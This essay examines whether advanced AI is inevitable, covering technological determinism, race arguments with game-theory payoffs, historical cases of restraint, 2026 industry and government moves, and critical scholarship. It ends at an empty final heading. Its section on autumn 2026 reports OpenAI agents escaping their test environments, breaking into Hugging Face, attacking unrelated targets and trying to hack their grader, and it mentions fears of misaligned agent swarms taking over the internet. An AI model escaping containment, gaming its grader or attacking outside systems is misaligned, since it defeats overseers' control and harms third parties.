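# Is advanced AI inevitable, or can its development be refused?

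## What it means to call advanced AI inevitable

In debates about the future of artificial intelligence, "advanced AI" usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at intellectual work in general. Many of the people who build it, fund it or make policy for it believe it is inevitable, meaning that it will come whatever any one company or country decides. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". The journalist Garrison Lovely, who quotes the remark in his newsletter Obsolete, replies that technology is the product of deliberate human choices and that none of it is inevitable. Critical scholars and safety campaigners mostly agree with Lovely, though for different reasons.

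Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Some critics reject the term, and definitions differ. Under the looser ones, AGI already exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. For anyone who thinks AGI is already here, the open question is whether superintelligence must follow. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build at very large cost.

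### Several claims in one word

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of three claims. The long-run claim is that someone will eventually build it if science and technology continue. The race claim is that if one developer or country holds back, another will build it about as soon. The powerlessness claim is that no collective decision, by law or treaty, could stop or greatly delay it.

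The long-run claim can be true when the race claim is false. Somebody was probably always going to develop penicillin, but for eleven years nobody raced to do it. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) recounts that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, and that nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

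The race claim can be true while powerlessness is false, as it was for chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. A manufacturer that gave them up alone in 1980 would have lost customers to competitors, as the race claim implies, but governments phased them out together under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Powerlessness could also be true without a race, if one company were so far ahead that its decision to stop would delay advanced AI by ten years, but no parliament or treaty could make it stop. A permanent worldwide ban would make the long-run claim false even if every developer who quit before the ban would have been replaced within a month.

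Taken literally, Altman's sentence supports at most the long-run claim. Lovely reports an argument from inside the AI companies that somebody less responsible will build AGI if they do not. That argument also depends on the race claim.

A fourth claim is that everyone must adopt AI or fall behind. In *Is AI dominance inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits finds this claim in advice to firms, teachers and armies. It concerns the use of AI, so it can be false even if all the claims about building AI are true. A school can keep a superintelligence out of the classroom even if someone has built one. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which seemed unavoidable until American school districts began to ban them.

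What a person proposes to refuse matters just as much. A hospital that declines to buy a diagnostic model refuses one use of AI. A legislature that bans superintelligence until its makers meet stated conditions refuses one kind of system and leaves the rest alone, which is usually called prohibition. People who object only to the speed of development may want pacing, in which capabilities grow more slowly while training continues, or a pause, which temporarily stops the training of more capable models. A few would give up AI development entirely. Grace uses "slowing down" broadly, to include reducing funding for AI generally, shifting effort towards less risky work, and halting particular categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety. A rival's progress is a serious objection to a pause by one company, but not to the hospital's decision.

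### Does technology follow its own logic?

Most talk of inevitability draws on an older doctrine called technological determinism, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Writers such as Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Langdon Winner described technology as having something close to a will of its own. Ellul accepted that people make choices, but thought they were under pressure to choose whatever works best. A later generation of sociologists and historians studied the records of particular inventions and found no such force. They found rival ideas and dead ends, and they argued that the bicycle, for example, might have turned out quite differently. Their position, social constructivism, is that society shapes technology. Scholars came to use "determinist" mainly for their opponents.

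Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to rescue the idea in a 2015 paper and again in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He divides it into several claims. One, which he calls technological politics, is that people build their aims into things. This is hard to deny, since the planners of the Paris boulevards made the streets straight so that cavalry could be used against riots. Another is technological momentum, or inertia from sunk costs. American cities spread out around the car and now can hardly do without it, and data centres may come to have the same effect. A third, which Winner stressed, is that unintended consequences push history in directions nobody chose. The boldest is that technology has a long-run direction that no group's efforts alter much.

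On that last claim, Dafoe thinks the two camps talked past each other because they worked at different scales. A historian who finds decisions in a close study of one laboratory and an economist who finds trends in centuries of data can both be right. He compares them to scientists studying the sea. Those who study wind and thrown stones can explain ripples well, but they would be foolish to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the water rises with the Moon, even if the colleague cannot yet explain how.

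The determinists did lack a mechanism, and Dafoe proposes military and economic competition. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, its neighbours come under pressure to follow. Those that refuse lose resources to those that adopt it. Over a long enough period, only the ways of living that compete well survive. War can be rare, because governments and firms anticipate the pressure and adapt before it arrives.

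His test case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who brought gunmaking under central control and, in his telling, paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the craft was lost. That overstates the loss, since farmers kept firearms to drive off boar and deer. The arrangement lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised.

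This mechanism supports the race claim better than the idea that technology has a will of its own, but it yields a forecast about AI only under several conditions. Some rival must remain outside the restraint, so the mechanism is no argument against an agreement that binds all the serious competitors. The pressure must also be strong and quick. Japan, protected by the sea, resisted it for two centuries, and Dafoe grants that military competition has weakened in the modern era. Above all, the technology must benefit the group that adopts it. Grace argues that if a kind of AI would do its own creators far more harm than good, no deep economic force pushes anyone to make it, and people would build it only by mistake. The central disagreement is whether superintelligence is that kind of AI, which a theory of competition cannot settle.

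### Bostrom's conjecture

The most careful statement of the long-run claim is the Technological Completion Conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) sets out in *The Future of Humanity*. He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humans will eventually have "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that neglect will not keep a technology undiscovered for ever, because better instruments and general understanding make it easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough.

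Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so hard to reach that no amount of work would achieve it. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though science continues. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind. Someone could also accept the conjecture but believe that its condition won't hold, because research will effectively stop at some point.

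Bostrom's conjecture sets no date. He allows that funding can bring some capabilities forward relative to others, so a delay of fifty or even five hundred years would be consistent with it. He also notes that a capability will not necessarily be used once it exists, and he declines to call the growth of technology "progress", because more capability need not make things go better. So even if the conjecture is true, it gives nobody a reason to build. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how rival camps talk about AI risk, count Bostrom's later work among the writings that treat AGI as an unavoidable milestone, but his 2009 formulation is much more guarded.

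### The futurists and the accelerationists

Others call advanced AI inevitable without qualification. Bostrom reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues from exponential trends that technological development is still accelerating. By 2005 Kurzweil was claiming that machines would inevitably surpass human intelligence. But such trends continue only while people keep paying for the technology, as the history of nuclear power shows. Rick Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) describes how each doubling of nuclear capacity at first cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs began to rise in both the United States and France.

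Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, relied on simultaneous invention as evidence in *What Technology Wants* (2010). Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and the history of science has many such pairs. If two people working apart reach the same device together, it can hardly matter much who invents it. Dafoe argues similarly that the main ideas behind neural networks long had little effect because computing was too expensive, and that once it became cheap enough, any doctoral student could experiment and somebody was bound to find out what worked. These cases are good evidence that ideas become easier to discover as conditions change. But the people who made the same invention at the same time were already looking for it, and had the means and permission to do so. A frontier model today also costs far more than any student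 can spend, so the decisions of a small number of people still matter.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that argues from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from a theory about the origin of life, according to which matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. They treat evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive examples of this tendency, and propose to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. A reader's comment beneath the notes illustrates the main objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor is right about the chemistry, but it does not follow that the woman should go untreated. The argument is also weak as a prediction,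 since a tendency of matter over billions of years does not show that AGI in particular will be developed, or that it will happen this century.

The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* moves from thermodynamics to markets. He professes belief in a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever, in a passage reproduced by Gizmodo. But he also calls for the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology to ensure that Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" comes true, in a passage quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project. If the law needs deliberate propulsion, its outcome depends on what people choose to do. Andreessen also warns that slowing AI will cause deaths, and Jezos and bayeslord complain that over-regulation slows progress. These positions contradict the claim that people are powerless over AI's development. If regulation can slow AI, then collective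 decisions work, and the dispute is over whether to make them.

### When people held back

"Empirically, the world doesn't pursue every technology," Grace writes; "it barely pursues any technologies." She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of caution or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, and vaccines against strep A, for which American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The list is more a source of research questions than a set of findings. AI Impacts, the research group where she works, keeps a longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, but marks only three of its cases of people resisting a tempting technology as investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The cases below vary considerably in how hard the temptation was to resist.

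Human reproductive cloning is a clear example of a technology that was wrongly forecast as inevitable. After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton imposed a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. The physicist Richard Seed declared in 1998 that human cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he did not. A Wired cover story in February 2001 predicted it would happen within twelve months. Dave Karpf reviewed these predictions in *the myth of technological inevitability* (2024) and found that none had come true. Nobody had to police the world's laboratories to prevent human cloning. Dolly took 277 attempts, and a secret human project would have required a whole team to risk their careers by deceiving their university's ethics board.

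There was little temptation to clone humans, though. Karpf himself thinks the case for making human copies was never compelling, whereas companies already sell AI to willing customers. A quarter of a century without a human clone can't test a claim about the long run, but it does count against the race claim, which Seed had made in almost the same words.

The rules on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, were a much milder kind of restraint. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California replaced the suspension with safety rules graded by risk, and still forbade the most dangerous work. Researchers gave up some months of work and, for a few years, some freedom of method. They policed themselves at first. Then the US National Institutes of Health made its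 own guidelines a condition of funding, and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. The incentive to break the rules was scientific credit, because commercial profit was only beginning to appear.

Advocates of caution about AI have followed the Asilomar model. Blue and Hogan (2024) see the likeness in the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that held an invitation-only conference, issued principles and later called for a temporary pause. They object that it also repeated the faults of Asilomar, where experts wrote rules for technology among themselves. The biologists at Asilomar acted when their field was young and small, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo can work the same way in AI, where many people have already staked their careers. Asilomar is a precedent for a short pause followed by rules, but a poor one for refusal, because the biologists always meant to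 continue.

The restraint on biological weapons was meant to be permanent. The United States renounced them in 1969, and the 1972 convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret programme, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical front, into the early 1990s. The race claim came true in this case, since one side held back and the other built anyway. Yet most states have kept to the ban for half a century, and the American decision did no obvious harm to American security. One reason may be that the weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear missiles; Grace wonders in passing whether such weapons "just aren't useful". Few people would say that of advanced AI. A large data centre is harder to hide than a fermenter, but Korzekwa notes that it may be difficult to tell from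 outside whether one is training an AI or updating a search engine.

Nuclear power is the example of restraint where a lot of money was at stake. Italy banned it after a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. According to Korzekwa, American safety rules raised construction costs tenfold. He estimates that such choices have cost some countries up to tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths, mostly because coal is dirtier. The AI Impacts list gives a lower range of $1 billion to $10 billion. Legislatures and regulators enforced the restraint with support from a public that remembered accidents, and it has lasted for decades. This is strong evidence that a rich country can refuse a profitable technology. It is weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because France kept building nuclear plants.

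Nuclear power most resembles AI in its hardware. Korzekwa expects its lessons to carry over better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track, as frontier training does now. He also notes two differences that weaken the comparison. The harm from reactors grows roughly with their number, so building fewer of them reduces it, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. And much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. He says the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show real resistance to temptation is this uncertainty about who would have gained, and he expects the makers of AI to capture its value more easily.

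## The argument that someone will build it regardless

Companies expect to make a great deal of money from AI, and the commonest argument that nobody can refuse it builds on that expectation:

1. Advanced AI is feasible.
2. Its rewards are very large.
3. Several actors can build it.
4. None of them can trust the others to hold back.
5. So someone will build it, whatever any one of them decides.

If the next builder is close behind, the conclusion amounts to the race claim. Many developers go further and reason that, since someone will build advanced AI anyway, careful people should build it first.

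### Who makes the argument

OpenAI began with this reasoning. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email, later made public through their lawsuit, that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he thought, it would be better for someone other than Google to get there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December.

Several OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and says that how they build it matters enormously. He argues that a careful company could show the others that responsible practices are possible, and so make the total risk smaller than if the company did not exist. He calls this a Race to the Top, and denies that it means rushing to build safe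 AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* is blunter about countries, saying that democracies must lead in AI and authoritarian regimes must not.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, bases his argument on the spread of knowledge. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, he credited open research and free software, some of it Meta's. Open-source developers add that nobody can recall a model once its files are on the internet. LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not through today's language models. Unlike Altman, he concludes that research should stay open so that no single company controls the result.

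Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to states in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that China could catch up by stealing American models or building more power stations and data centres, and that the United States needed a healthy lead partly to leave itself time for safety. The US government holds a simpler version. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that America stays ahead.

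### Which game are they playing?

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Now suppose that a developer who races alone wins with an unsafe system that harms the winner too. It then gets 2 instead of 4, and the other numbers stay the same.

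| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival holds | Your payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when a lone win is good for the winner | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when a lone win also harms the winner | 2 | 1 |

With the original numbers, racing is always better, because a developer gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that the rival will hold does not help, because racing still gets 4 rather than 3. Any fine for racing worth more than 1 would make holding the better choice whatever the rival does.

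With the changed number, the best choice depends on how likely you think the rival is to hold. If that probability is *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* from holding and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so holding is better whenever *p* is above one half. This is an assurance game, and here credible evidence that the rival is holding can be enough to make holding the better choice, without any fine. The required confidence depends on the payoff from racing while the rival holds. If that payoff is 2.5 instead of 2, *p* must exceed two thirds, and if it is 3 or more, holding is not strictly better at any value of *p*.

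People who disagree about slowing down may agree about human nature and disagree about the payoffs. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), which describes a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. That would be an assurance game, because the swarm's makers use the internet too.

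Real developers also have more than one rival. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht warns that nearly all the risk remains if one major developer defects. A company that thinks each of five rivals is 85 percent likely to hold, independently of the others, should put the chance that all five will hold at 44 percent, which is too low to justify holding in the assurance game above.

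### Testing the premises

Few people in this dispute deny that advanced AI is feasible, and the rewards are plainly large, at least for the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But the argument depends on the rewards going to whoever moves fastest, and haste can cause delays. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier developer might have reached the same point just as soon.

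The third premise is weaker than it sounds because the "several" actors are few. In September 2026, chief executives or founders of the four biggest AI labs, as ranked in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), endorsed slower development. All four labs are American or belong to American companies. LeCun is right that ideas spread, but chips and money spread much less easily.

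China is the most important rival in this argument. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that Chinese labs are six to nine months behind American ones and that the United States has about seven times as much compute. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones. Chinese engineers have kept up partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This complicates the race claim, because if American labs stopped, Chinese labs would have less to learn from and could take much longer than six to nine months to close the gap alone.

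Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and he thinks this matters more than its lead of a few months in research. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because adding more experiments and AI researchers brings diminishing returns. The United States could therefore use some of its lead to work on safety and security, then match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips. He calls the analysis preliminary, and it would be weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not. He also points out that a lead isn't real if a rival can steal the technology overnight, which is a danger however fast development goes.

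It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. Wang describes a government focused on manufacturing and on using AI across the economy, and some Chinese researchers who expect more from robotics than from ever larger models. Beijing restricts purchases of Nvidia's chips so that its labs will buy domestic ones, which would be an odd policy if it were racing to build superintelligence. But DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his company's goal, and a government can change its priorities faster than it can build a chip industry. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it would need to lead on, by how much, and for how long. A small lead in models would not obviously produce military domination.

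The fourth premise, distrust, arises partly because people believe the argument's conclusion. In the assurance game, a developer convinced that its rival will race should race, and the rival, seeing this, should race too. Altman feared Google and responded by starting another company. Anthropic's founders were uneasy about the field and started a third. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to imitate its safety practices.

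The belief can also persist after the rival is no longer a threat. Obsolete notes that Altman was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, when he said that technology happens because it is possible. Many of the scientists there had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only physicist known to have left because of that finding.

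A self-fulfilling belief can still be true. A depositor who refuses to join a bank run loses her savings anyway. But because the belief is self-fulfilling, the fourth premise can stop being true if developers can show one another that they are holding back.

### From "someone will" to "so we should"

Even if all the argument's premises hold, it does not follow that a person should help build advanced AI. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who opposes chemical weapons but could get a job developing them. If George refuses, a keener man will take the job and work faster. Williams denied that this settles what George ought to do.

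The argument is also stronger in George's case than in the case of AI. There is only one job, so George keeps the keener man out by taking it, but the number of AI developers is not fixed. Google kept developing AI after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, as did OpenAI after some of its staff founded Anthropic. Suppose a careless developer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 10 percent chance. If the careful developer replaces the careless one, the risk halves. If both build AI, and their chances are independent, the risk rises to 28 percent.

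A careful newcomer therefore has to displace the others, slow them, or make them more careful, by enough to outweigh whatever speed it adds. Amodei describes one mechanism. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is believable, though the evidence is his own recollection. He says it also works, but less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. So it is a stronger reason to be an admired employer near the frontier than to push the frontier forward.

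### The autumn of 2026

Events then gave the race claim something like a test. Over the summer OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei recounts that the swarm attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. He was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. On 12 September he proposed three steps:

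- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
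- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

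Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction that evening, as Berkowitz records. Altman later wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

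Mark Zuckerberg refused to join calls for a coordinated approach. He wrote that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that companies face significant liability for harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds his example that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. In effect he denies that there is a dilemma, because on his account recklessness is against a company's interests even when it acts alone. That is plausible for harms a court can price, but much less so for a catastrophe whose damages exceed everything the company owns. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has also said AI companies should "run as fast as they can", as *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports.

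According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Scott Singer told Leicht he thinks Beijing's answer reflected its rivalry with Washington and could change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. That would give them reason to think they were in an assurance game.

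The American and Chinese governments did talk. Before Xi Jinping came to the White House on 24 September, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, guessed that Xi might respond to a request to slow down by telling the Americans to do something about their own AI if it was spinning out of control. The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauded these steps.

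On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of these limits how fast a company may improve its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was "a start".

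On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, with an outline for legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones.

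None of this legally binds anyone to slow down. The September endorsements were social media posts. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a hotline is for reporting accidents and doesn't limit the training that leads to them. Anthropic chose its delay and waiting period and can end either. Amodei's proposed speed limit would bind companies only if Congress enacted it.

Anthropic and Meta each held back alone for weeks or months, which is evidence against the strongest form of the race claim, that no company can risk doing so. The record fits a milder form, in which companies hold back by less than their lead. Waiting periods give a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is apparently prepared to wait four to six times longer than it did alone if its rivals must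 wait too.

### Why pacing and not a pause

In the same November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The case for infeasibility depends on China. Berkowitz quotes his view that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, beyond which unpaced Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Wang's figures put the lead at six to nine months. A six-week delay would use roughly 15 to 23 percent of it, if the leading company is the one that delays. Pacing can therefore fit within the lead, but an open-ended pause would eventually use it all unless China joined in.

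The case that delaying AI is undesirable depends on how the extra time would be used. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so extra time is now valuable, as long as companies keep working with capable systems during it.

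In his two essays, Amodei wants more time than he thinks America can take without losing its lead. He hopes that slowing down might give alignment research "an extra year or two". But if the lead over China is six to nine months, and the lead sets the limit, democracies cannot gain that much time by themselves. He needs China to cooperate, tighter export controls to lengthen the lead, or Parrack to be right that the advantage in compute amounts to a lead of years. If China would cooperate on a two-year slowdown, it is harder to see why a pause should be infeasible. Amodei could answer that a speed limit would require Beijing to give up much less than a halt would, and he could still argue that a halt is undesirable.

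## The argument that AI development is a political choice

Amodei's case against a pause treats the ambitions of rival states as a fact that American policy has to work around. Critical scholars of technology begin with the people who decided to build these systems, and with whose money. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI is an artefact that identifiable people decide to build.
2. Its present form depends on money, law, energy and data that could go elsewhere.
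3. Calling it inevitable hides those decisions and weakens opposition to them.

They conclude that whether to build advanced AI, and in what form, is a political choice that the public can and should make.

### Who decides, and with what

Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argues for the first premise. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, she said that people build AI and so have options, "starting with the option of not building it", but that they have come to treat it like the weather, which they can prepare for but not change. She also said that a very small group usually makes the decisions, and that money spent on AI, some of it from taxpayers and pension funds, is not spent on anything else.

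Much of the second premise comes from *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. Around 2012, researchers found that existing algorithms improved substantially with more data and computing power. The institute observes that this suited the companies that already had most of both, and that they quickly hired the talent as well. Dignum points out that other kinds of AI, which work from rules and causes, are easier to inspect and regulate but now get far less attention.

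Law also shapes the form AI takes today. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) attributes the ban partly to the promise of AGI. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, finds similar choices in AI research. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), she and her colleagues studied 100 influential papers from two leading conferences. Only 15 percent connected their project to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed possible harms. In 2020, she and Vinay Prabhu reported racist and misogynistic labels in a collection of 80 million small images that MIT researchers had assembled for training AI. MIT withdrew the collection and asked others to delete their copies. So a decision about data can be reversed, but other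 researchers later assembled collections with billions of images, which Birhane also audited.

In support of the third premise, the AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its promised benefits are so large and vague that they can excuse any present harm. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people aren't organised to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of doing it. The institute adds that the race claim gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use.

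Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, go further and call AGI a myth. They say the term doesn't refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive, and that people define it to suit themselves. In one leaked agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI defined it as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. Executives can use the term to raise enormous sums without having to answer for what their products do now. An article for activists in Waging Nonviolence (2026) similarly argues that constant marketing can make acquiescence feel inevitable, and that technology companies are counting on this.

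### Does it follow that the public can refuse?

AI development is like a traffic jam, in which every driver chose to drive but no driver can end the jam. Dignum's premise refutes the view that technology develops by its own logic, but most people who make the race claim think instead that each developer's choices constrain the others. If a very small group decides, the public can choose otherwise only if it has some power over that group, and no single public has power over developers in both America and China. The critics' conclusion could still be true, since cities do reduce traffic by charging drivers and closing roads. But it needs a further premise, that governments can act together, which the first three premises don't support.

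It would also be a mistake to infer from the third premise that AI companies are wrong about AGI. They profit from the belief that it is coming, which is a good reason to check their evidence, but the belief may still be true.

Events in 2026 count against the claim that talk of inevitability weakens opposition to AI. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that American authorities passed 173 moratoriums on data centres in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. If the talk was meant to keep the public quiet, it failed. It may have worked better on governments, as the AI Now Institute suspected. President Trump, for example, cited the AI race when he rejected a slowdown.

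Later events have weakened the claim that AGI is a myth more than the argument's other claims. In 2025 Hanna and Bender described chatbots as good only at predicting words from other words. The AI Now Institute cited scholars who held that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made, and a survey in which 76 percent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Then, in October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis was true and built many other results on it. Lance Fortnow recounts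 in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The system could not have remixed a human proof, because none existed. Most intellectual work is not proving theorems, and Hanna and Bender were right that "AGI" is a vague term, but their case against the term is now much stronger than their case against the technology.

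The critics can reply that their argument about power holds whether or not the technology works. The AI Now Institute noted in 2025 that AGI, if achieved, would further concentrate power in the companies that already control computing and data. Employers can also cut jobs because of what AI is promised to do, before anyone has tested whether it can do the work. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that US employers cut more than 100,000 jobs in 2026 while citing AI as the reason. It also cites a study in which 56 percent of companies that announced staff cuts saw their shares fall over the following months.

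This is a good reply, but it makes refusal harder to justify. The public would lose nothing by giving up AI if it were a sham, but AI that can settle a famous problem in computer science may also find medicines. Anyone who wants to refuse it has to explain why refusal is worth losing those medicines, or how to keep them and refuse the rest.

### Reform or refusal

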